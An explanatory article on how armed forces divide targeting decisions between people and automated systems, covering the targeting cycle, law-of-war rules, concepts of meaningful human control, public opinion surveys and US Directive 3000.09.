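# Dividing military decisions between people and automated systems

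## Military decisions and the people and machines that share them

Armed forces use automated systems to watch a battlefield, recognise what is on it, propose targets and plans, and sometimes strike. Dividing military decisions between people and these systems means deciding whether a person, a machine, or both together will handle each step that leads to the use of force. The problem predates the current interest in AI. In the 1980s the United States fielded two air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once operators had switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

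Since then, software has spread to most of the steps before a shot, largely because sensors collect far more than staffs can look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think tank's explainer on the US military's main targeting software, cites an estimate by a satellite company's technology chief that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of that company's images. Some forces are also short of people. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, writes that the Japanese and British militaries hope AI will make up for poor recruitment.

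A force that wants to choose how to divide the work, rather than accept whatever division comes with its software, has to decide what the human part is for, assign the tasks, design jobs that people can do, test the result, review its legality and monitor it in use. This requires some knowledge of how militaries make decisions.

### One target, from guidance to assessment

In military usage, targeting starts long before anyone aims a weapon. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* describes it as selecting and prioritising targets and "matching the appropriate response to them". The response may be a bomb, jamming or a cyber operation. The targeting cycle, which NATO divides into six phases, runs from setting objectives through finding, checking and approving targets to striking them and assessing the result. An enemy field headquarters, like those Tollast, Sylvia and Savill describe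 in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), is a convenient example to follow through these phases.

Politicians and senior commanders are responsible for the first phase. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves the kinds of target the force may attack, and the joint commander turns that decision into objectives, limits and delegations of authority.

In the second phase, target development, staff find and check particular targets. Suppose direction-finding equipment picks up a type of satellite-communications signal that enemy headquarters use. Software helps with sensing by matching the signal with other reports from the same area. Image-recognition models help with identification by marking vehicles in drone or satellite pictures for an analyst to confirm or reject. None of this proves that the target is a headquarters, and Tollast and colleagues warn that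 direction-finding loses accuracy at long range and that an enemy can transmit false signals. Unless the spot is remote and empty, staff will therefore want to check it with a second kind of sensor before anyone fires. Legal advisers also help check the target. A validation board then clears the headquarters for the target list or a restricted list; a protected site goes on the no-strike list.

Staff also have to rank their targets. In US air planning, they have done much of this with spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how this can go wrong when one command moves a target to the no-strike list but another works from an old copy, and someone attacks the target. A shared database prevents this, but an error in it reaches everyone at once.

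The third phase matches means to targets. For example, if a headquarters is in a village, planners may prefer to jam it rather than strike it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon and plan the attack for a given target. They find it much more promising for allocating the available aircraft and munitions across hundreds of targets, since parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day. This is a forecast from commercial practice, which no air headquarters has yet demonstrated. Planners also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that would keep watching the area and raise an alert when people enter it or the scene has changed since the estimate.

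Then the commander approves the ranked list. If staff cannot remove the risk to civilians, the commander hears the options and approves or cancels the attack. The fifth phase turns approval into orders, which software can format and send to the firing unit as soon as a person agrees. In the sixth phase, staff assess what the attack did to the target, how the weapon performed and who else was harmed, and recommend striking again or taking the target off the list. Software stores these assessments and helps compare reports. The results, including any mistakes in them, feed into the next round of the cycle.

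How much care each step gets depends on the time available. Deliberate targets are those that staff know about and plan for in advance, so each step can take longer. The US air planning cycle, for example, takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of the flying day. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late for that process, normally within the current 24 hours. A headquarters that keeps moving will often be a dynamic target. The United Kingdom is planning a network linking sensors to weapons, the Digital Targeting Web, to multiply dynamic strikes in particular.

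### Three rules from the law of war

NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, and an attack is not lawful just because the target is on a target list. The assessment relies mainly on three rules.

**Distinction** means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Some objects have both military and civilian uses, such as a phone mast that serves enemy drone crews and local families. Commanders must judge in good faith, on the information they have at the time, whether such an object counts as a military objective. If it does, the next rule still applies.

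**Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule does not ban all civilian deaths or set an acceptable number. In practice, as Tollast and colleagues explain, staff quantify and reduce the risk, and then someone with the proper authority has to accept the remaining risk.

**Precautions in attack** require those who plan and decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the facts change. NATO reads "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, using all the information reasonably available. On that reading, a new sensor or database arguably increases how much a force ought to check, because it makes more information available.

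Software can supply some of the information needed to judge whether an attack is lawful. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports that Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished this information from the judgement itself at a 2023 panel. A program that recognises the shape of a tank, or a weapon in someone's hands, provides a technical stand-in for a legal judgement. Whether a soldier may attack that tank or person at that moment depends on how people are behaving and who else is there. Davison warned of a model that learns to pick out men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. Those features are not a lawful basis for an attack, so a system using the model would have an unlawful practice built into it.

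### Advice and action

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally makes. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher, said the two differ in their link to physical force, because a decision-support system's output has no effect until a human acts on it.

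The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support has shaped diplomacy. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have covered only weapons that strike by themselves. But the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) argues that the most controversial use of AI in recent war, Israel's in Gaza, is decision support. There, algorithms generate lists of people and buildings, and humans decide whether to strike.

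"A person decides" can describe many different arrangements. Bode distinguishes software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen next, and software that prescribes a course of action. The US system in the CSIS explainer goes from description to prescription on one screen. A model puts a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, with figures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect.

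The user can refuse at every point but cannot consider something that never reached the screen. The model draws no box around anything that scores below a confidence level someone has set, so an analyst who looks only at boxes will miss it. A ranking by time to strike puts the quickest option first, even if another would be less dangerous to the people nearby. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales who also spoke on the panel, thought the important change was from detecting objects to proposing actions, because people further along can catch errors when software only detects objects, but there is much less human buffer when it selects actions.

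Weapons can also be hard to place in one of the two categories. Patriot and Aegis can move from one to the other when an operator turns on a mode. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, usually wait for human approval, but Bode cites reports from Ukraine of some that use force without it in the final stage. Tollast and colleagues suggest that a drone could inspect something a satellite has detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. The satellite, drone and gun are not autonomous weapons individually, but connected this way they would find and strike a target with nobody in between. The two categories remain useful for asking whether force can be used without a person acting, but they do not show how much the person contributes.

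### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described by where a person stands in relation to a decision loop. With a person *in* the loop, an operator has to authorise the release of force. With a person *on* the loop, the system can detect targets and fire on them by itself while the operator supervises, perhaps with a veto that expires after a set time. With a person *out of* the loop (Bode writes "off"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks without human involvement. The first two differ in that if the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead only when the operator is on the loop.

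Writers do not use the terms consistently. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, a Modern War Institute article by a retired US Army targeting officer, argues that commanders should remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop. But a commander who must approve each strike is in the loop by Bode's definition.

Governments often treat a person in or on the loop as the answer to calls for "meaningful human control", a contested standard. Bode objects that this directs attention to the end of the process. Designers do tend to put the person there. In *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence*, for example, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff (2022) reserve the final stage of verifying and authorising a fire mission for people. Decisions at that stage depend on the choices made in earlier ones.

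The people who share in a military decision include those who designed the equipment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder signal, but crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military signal, and the captain, who was in the loop, authorised two missiles. The official investigation blamed human error under stress. As the Lieber Institute recounts, though, the display showed the plane's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so the crew had to compare readings and calculate the rate in their heads or by hand during a gun battle with speedboats. A systems engineer had suggested showing the rate, but the design went ahead without it. That design choice, made long before the ship sailed, is only part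 of the explanation, because it does not account for the misreported transponder signal.

Buyers' choices can also affect how people and machines share military decisions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting software in 90-day rounds, while a contractor brought in and dropped the companies that supplied algorithms. An analyst who has learned when to distrust one model's labels may find that a different model is producing them a few months later.

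Commanders also decide who must approve a strike. David Deptula, who helped run the air campaign in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war nobody could drop a bomb there without approval from the four-star general in charge of US Central Command. He complained that policy limited the decisions, not intelligence or technology. Requiring senior approval does not correct faulty data, however, and an approver has little reason to refuse a strike if the file describes a military site. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 civilians, to what appears to have been faulty historical data.

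### The same software, different jobs

Engineers and social scientists use the term "sociotechnical system" for people, machines, procedures and organisation taken as one system, whose behaviour depends on how they fit together. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what role a piece of software leaves to people without knowing how many people there are, what they have to do and how much time they have to do it.

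In 18th Airborne Corps exercises that built up to live fire at practice targets, a cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff, Probasco reports. Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. As an illustration, a cell of 20 working at that pace and doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of staff time per decision. If procedure required an analyst, a lawyer and a commander to look at each target, each would have 24 seconds, in which a lawyer could do little more than confirm what is on the screen. With 200 people using the same software at the same pace, each reviewer would have four minutes, which allows at least a look at a second source.

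Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that users can lay out the workflow so that steps run side by side or strictly one after another. Writing about ammunition supply, they add that planners can use the time they save to react faster or to review plans more thoroughly. Klonowska likewise notes that a user with one hour to decide will deal with a decision-support system quite differently from a user with five.

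Tollast and colleagues describe a dispute over why digital targeting harms civilians. Some scholars blame the military's procedures and its tolerance for such harm. Others hold that the systems carry risks of their own, which armed forces are not addressing. The Vincennes case suggests that these causes are hard to separate, since a poor display caused harm through the actions of a crew under fire. But attributing harm to many causes can leave nobody answerable. The Lieber Institute accepts that responsibility will be spread over many people and considers this better than searching for a single culprit. RUSI says more bluntly that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for Minab.

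British planners have made "automation by default, human by exception" a principle of their targeting network. The human role under that rule depends almost entirely on what counts as an exception, and someone has to decide that before the network presents its first target.

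## What human control should achieve

British planners cannot apply "human by exception" until someone has decided what human involvement should achieve. People who write about military AI give several reasons for keeping humans in decisions about force. These reasons usually lead to the same advice, that a competent person should check before anyone shoots, but they lead to different advice when time is short or when the machine does the task better than the person would.

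*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes two broad motives for human involvement, which are to meet legal and ethical obligations and to make the system perform well. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, divides the first motive into protecting human dignity, helping forces comply with the law and holding people accountable for unlawful acts. That gives four purposes: lawful outcomes, moral responsibility, respect for the people targeted, and military effectiveness.

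### Four purposes and one headquarters

Suppose the enemy field headquarters from the earlier example is in a village. Software has matched a satellite-communications signal with drone pictures of some trucks. It proposes a strike and estimates the risk to the villagers.

A force that cares about lawful outcomes should put people wherever they catch the software's errors. That is probably early on, when staff check whether the signal is genuine and who lives nearby, because the officer who gives final approval sees mostly the results of that work. Someone should also watch the village until the last moment and call off the attack if a family arrives. But if trials showed that the software mistook civilian buildings for headquarters less often than analysts did, and that analysts who overruled it usually made things worse, the same force would have a reason to remove them from that step.

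Moral responsibility requires somebody who understands what the system does and can fairly answer for it. The commander who accepts the risk to the village is the obvious candidate. But a commander who does not understand how the software matches signals cannot fairly answer for a false match, so some of the responsibility belongs to whoever built, tested or bought the software months before the strike.

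Respect for the people targeted is the purpose that can least be traded for other benefits. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, argues that the rights to life and dignity would rule out full autonomy in the use of force even if autonomous weapons came to surpass human targeting and could save many lives. On this view, a person has to decide whether to attack these particular people in this village, fairly close to the time of the attack, even if a machine would make fewer errors. But the villagers might well prefer the more accurate machine, and anyone who holds Heyns's position has to accept that. His argument also applies much less to jamming the headquarters than to bombing it.

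For military effectiveness, people should be involved where they improve the result more than the delay harms it. An intelligence officer might point out that an enemy headquarters is more useful intact because its signals reveal the enemy's plans. When a missile is approaching a ship, though, a person may have no useful role during the engagement. Boardman and McNeish give point defence as a case where the required speed can make live supervision impossible.

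A force can pursue all four purposes only if people are involved at several points. A single approval step just before the strike mainly serves the third purpose, and only if the person approving has a chance to think.

### Article 36's proposal

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013 a British minister assured parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that practically any weapon would meet this standard, because nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission. In its 2011 doctrine, the defence ministry had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data without anyone's approval. The ministry added that this would be legal if the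 system properly assessed the legal principles.

Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack, and it listed three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and planners need to know about the target area, why anyone or anything suggested this object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there immediately and later.
- **Action.** A person has to take a positive step to start the attack. Letting a veto expire would not count.
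- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The information requirement applies to decision support as well as autonomous weapons, because an analyst who sees a box on a screen also needs to know why the software drew it.

Much depends on what counts as an "individual" attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack could include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, context and effects. This leaves open where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, written three years later, warned that people could interpret "an attack" ever more broadly until human legal judgement meant nothing. It also called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for timely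 human judgement and action.

The proposal does not condemn all automatic fire. Article 36 acknowledged that ships already carry anti-missile guns that fire by themselves. The argument for considering these guns lawful is that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long the gun runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits.

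A human action alone is also not enough. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made much the same point in a 2015 primer for an American think tank, with the example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Definitions of control along these lines usually require a conscious and informed decision, adequate information about the target, the weapon and the context, and a properly tested weapon. These definitions focus on what an operator knows and does around the time of an attack.

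### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see excellent reasons to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to do it. Staying inside is a product of that person's own mind, but it does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "mechanism" to include the machines, software and procedures through which people act, and so derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

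The first is **tracking**: the whole system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander will attack only if no children are present, and relies on a system to find out. Let C stand for "children are present". Then two things must hold:

1. If C were true, the system would report children.
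2. If C were false, the system would not report children.

The system's behaviour must also depend on whether children are present, so that the attack stops if they are. Getting one case right is not enough, because the test concerns what the system would have done in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise a satellite dish on a truck will pick out a television crew's van as readily as a military headquarters. They accept systems that work with probabilities and so are not perfectly reliable, which means someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

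The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The usual comparison is with a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because they had decided to drink.

The same person has to meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody trained them properly. Everyone acts in good faith, but no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap.

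This account applies to both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. It also allows a force to gain control by changing the machine's surroundings instead of the machine itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the civilian example of a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A military equivalent might be confining a weapon to open sea. They thought that weapons able to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would fail their test, but did not rule out that future ones could pass.

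An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be a crime. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, satisfies both conditions of the test. Tracking and tracing therefore help establish responsibility, but a force that wants lawful outcomes needs something more. Designers, legislators and commanders can also have different reasons, so someone must decide whose reasons are "relevant" and should guide the system. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, treats avoiding responsibility gaps as the point of the concept, and tries to clear up an ambiguity in existing accounts so that designers can use them.

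### Control before anyone launches a weapon

Writers disagree about how late the human decision must come. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders can keep control without an operator at the engagement stage if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon.

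Merel Ekelhof supports the emphasis on planning by describing an ordinary air strike. A pilot is sent to bomb a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. The briefing package contains the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and the weather. The pilot flies to the release area without ever seeing the compound. The onboard computer suggests when to release, the pilot authorises it, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. This pilot is in the loop on any definition, but cannot verify the target or revise the harm estimate. Ekelhof concludes that we should look for control in the organisation, across the people who plan, check and approve the mission, rather than in the cockpit.

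I find it hard to defend a strict operator-based standard against this example. If the pilot lacks meaningful control, then so does much conventional bombing, even though it involves no AI.

The planning account's weakness is that it relies too much on procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from far away and long before a weapon is used, but they doubt that a rule making commanders responsible will ensure they are able to exercise that control. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

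Planning and design are therefore two levels of the same control. Planners can choose a suitable weapon for the village only if they learn from the people who built and tested it how it behaves around civilians. Designers, in turn, need to know which missions the planners have in mind before they can build in suitable limits. Good work at one level does not make up for a failure at the other. The arrangement also suits fixed targets better than moving ones. A ground robot in a changing scene will soon face situations that no briefing covered, and then more depends on its design.

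### Six dimensions and one approval

These accounts describe what control consists of, but a force also needs to find out what is missing in a particular job. A NATO research team developed six dimensions for this, which Boardman and McNeish set out. Each is a matter of degree. The table applies them to an invented case in which an officer has two minutes to approve or reject the strike on the headquarters.

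| Dimension | What it covers | The officer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action the person can choose | The screen offers "approve" and "reject", but not jamming or waiting |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the person can change its behaviour, live or through limits set in advance | The officer can stop this strike but cannot change what the software nominates next |
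| Time | Whether the person can take in information, decide and act | Two minutes, one of which goes on loading the drone video |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice | The latest image is 40 minutes old |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the person knows where its information came from, how good it is and why it recommends this | The officer sees a high match score, but not that both reports came from one sensor |
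| Predictability | Whether the person can foresee how it will behave in different circumstances | Nobody has shown the officer what it does with a decoy transmitter |

The officer has some control on most of these dimensions, but averaging them would be a mistake because an officer with perfect knowledge but no time cannot change anything, and neither can one with an hour but no way to stop the strike. The dimensions also interact. Ten minutes would help this officer if they could request a new image, but would help very little if they could only keep looking at the old one.

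The list sets no threshold for any dimension, and how much is enough depends on the purpose. Two minutes might be the right compromise for military effectiveness if the headquarters is about to move, but it is much harder to defend as careful consideration of the lives of the people in the next house.

### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

Human control is nominal when a person formally approves or supervises but lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome in an informed way. Boardman and McNeish call this an illusion of control, and note that an organisation may include the person mainly to satisfy a policy.

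The person may then serve as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Suppose the satellite dish in the village turns out to belong to a clinic. The log shows the officer's name, the time and the word "approved", but not that the two matching reports had a single source, or who decided that two minutes would be enough.

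In the USS Vincennes case, the verdict of human error took attention away from the poor display, but the crew had also misreported what the equipment showed correctly. They were therefore not simply a crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine. Whether someone is a crumple zone depends on what they could have done differently with the information, time and authority they had.

Nominal control fails on all four purposes. It catches few errors, places responsibility on the wrong person, gives no real consideration to the people targeted, and still takes time. In one respect it is worse than open automation, because a force that openly removes the reviewer has to defend that choice. But removing a nominal reviewer is not necessarily an improvement, since even a hurried officer may notice something grossly wrong, and requiring a click limits how fast strikes can follow one another.

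### Whether control is the right aim

Boardman and McNeish report that Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, considers meaningful human control a problematic tool for law and policy because it is ambiguous and has no unifying theory. Several governments have raised the same concern. The vocabulary is loose. Boardman and McNeish list "appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive" among the adjectives in use, and "judgment", "involvement" and "supervision" among the nouns.

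Defenders mostly concede that the term is vague and say that the vagueness is useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps governments talk to each other and avoid an old quarrel over the difference between autonomy and automation, then try to define the term more precisely. Article 36, the group that popularised the phrase, describes it as a placeholder in *Evaluating human control*. The law of war already relies on open terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, although lawyers and armed forces have had decades to work out what those mean in practice. A treaty can therefore work with a vague term, but the vagueness is a serious problem for engineers, who cannot build "meaningful" control into a product until someone has specified the time, information and powers a person must have.

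Another objection is that human control removes the benefit of autonomy. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit their capacity so that humans can control them. Constant supervision needs a data link that an enemy can jam, and it slows decisions meant to be fast. They would replace control with command, modelled on the military philosophy of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

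In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

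This example is fictional, so it can explain the idea but cannot show that it works. It is also a forgiving case, because a commander can approve a detour late without much harm, whereas disapproving a strike late is useless. To use the same arrangement for weapons, a force would have to decide in advance what the machine does when it reaches a limit and cannot contact a commander. For a strike, the cautious choice is usually to hold fire.

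Much of the objection also depends on a narrow definition of meaningful human control, which Hepworth and colleagues define as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither, so on their account a vehicle that keeps responding to its commander's reasons while out of contact can be under control. They call this responsiveness tracking, and a commander's intent looks a lot like an attempt to secure it. Boardman and McNeish likewise count limits set in advance as a form of control, provided that people have first thought through the moral and legal contingencies.

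Researchers disagree, however, about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues hold that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that a chain of command does not help if nobody in it understands the system. Hepworth and colleagues' own comparison partly supports that reply. They judge that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding and commander's intent apply only in some contexts. Commanders can safely let human subordinates work unsupervised largely because of these three things.

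Ingvild Bode and others prefer the term "human agency", meaning people's capacity to deliberate, choose and act throughout the process. The term suits decision support, where software shapes much of the outcome before anyone gives final approval. But "agency" is no more precise than "control", and an organisation that wants to protect it must still ask how much time, information and power each person has. The choice of term matters less than whether it leads a force to examine the early steps as well as the final approval.

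### What people in nine countries accept

Armed forces also answer to the public, and public opinion is especially relevant to the claim that machines should not decide to kill. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between January and March 2026. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, with automation increasing within each group. The table gives the average ratings for three of the six.

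| Country | AI analyses satellite images for supply routes | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
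| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Support was about 0.2 to 0.65 points lower for AI that carries out attacks than for AI that suggests them. Automation alone seems to have bothered people much less. Respondents in China rated AI-controlled drones that jam enemy communications highest of all six uses.

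Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses taken together. Each additional point of belief that AI benefits society, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.45 points more support. Each additional point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force, was associated with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with overall support (−0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.01). For the autonomous lethal system, however, an increase of one standard deviation in moral opposition was associated with about 0.17 points less support, and the same increase in belief in AI's benefits with 0.74 points more. The separate analysis of the lethal system was not part of the registered plan, and none of these associations shows causation.

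Average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in eight of the nine countries, the average respondent leaned towards accepting a system that makes roughly this kind of decision on its own. The wording may explain part of this gap, since the question described a defence system attacking enemy units and did not mention civilians. Missing answers may also explain some of it, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six.

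The six uses also differed in more than their degree of automation, so the drop in support for the last one does not isolate the value people place on human control. Only that question explicitly mentioned human intervention. No question covered a strike that an officer had approved in two minutes from an old photograph.

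## What law and policy require of the human

As of December 2026, the mandatory human roles come from general duties in the law of war, which bind whoever plans or decides on an attack, and from armed forces' own policies. No treaty requires a person to approve each strike or sets a minimum time for approval. Governments have discussed a specific rule on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years, and in November they postponed the decision again.

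### Those who plan or decide

The main treaty text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, such as verifying the target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many similar rules as customary law.

The phrase "those who plan or decide" can cover several people in a targeting cell but not software. The Pentagon's law of war manual likewise states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons. A planner who relies on a program's match between a radio signal and a headquarters therefore still has a duty to verify the target, and needs some reason to think the match is correct.

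Article 57 does not specify who must call off an attack if the facts change. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. This limit is sensible for a soldier who has no radio, but it oddly means that nobody owes the duty when a weapon cannot be recalled after launch. The planner's earlier duties then matter more, because someone who picks such a weapon has to be surer beforehand about what it will hit.

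The treaty specifies what attackers must find out and avoid, but not how they must organise the work. Its drafters knew of weapons, chiefly mines, that nobody fires at a particular target. Governments dealt with mines in separate agreements and never adopted a general rule that a person must trigger every weapon.

Lawyers who think a person must approve each strike therefore have to derive that requirement from the general duties. They usually argue that proportionality is a value judgement about particular circumstances, which a machine cannot make. Their opponents answer that the commander can make it before launch. Both sides accept that a human makes the judgement, but they disagree about how long it remains valid. Suppose a commander checks at 10:00 that a valley contains no civilians, then sends a munition to search it for enemy vehicles. The valley is probably still clear of civilians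 at 10:10, but refugees may have arrived by 16:00. Existing law counts much more heavily against a six-hour search than a ten-minute one, but it sets no specific limit on a search's duration or area.

### US Directive 3000.09

American policy is unusually detailed. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a 2012 directive and kept its central requirement that the design of a weapon let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version contains the phrase "human in the loop", though people often take the requirement for a rule that a human must be in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 version, points out that the phrase is missing from the 2012 directive and that the directive does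 not ban autonomous weapons.

The directive's requirements depend on how officials classify the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input is autonomous, even if someone is watching and can override it. Unless exempt, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a slightly different three before fielding. The table applies these definitions to some invented cases.

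| Illustrative system | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Software, separate from any weapon, that nominates a headquarters for an officer to approve | Not a weapon system | No, the directive does not apply |
| Homing missile that an operator fires at one chosen truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition that searches a valley and attacks any truck of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
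| Crewed ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, local defence against objects is exempt |
| The same gun, set to fire on people who approach the ship | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, the exemption does not cover people as targets |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radios by itself | Autonomous | No, non-lethal and non-kinetic force against objects is exempt |

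The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These exemptions apply only if operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", as the definition of supervision requires. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines at all.

At the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input. The second review is more demanding because the controls, doctrine and training must by then "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgement. People must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and must monitor changes in its surroundings and use. Both reviews include a legal review.

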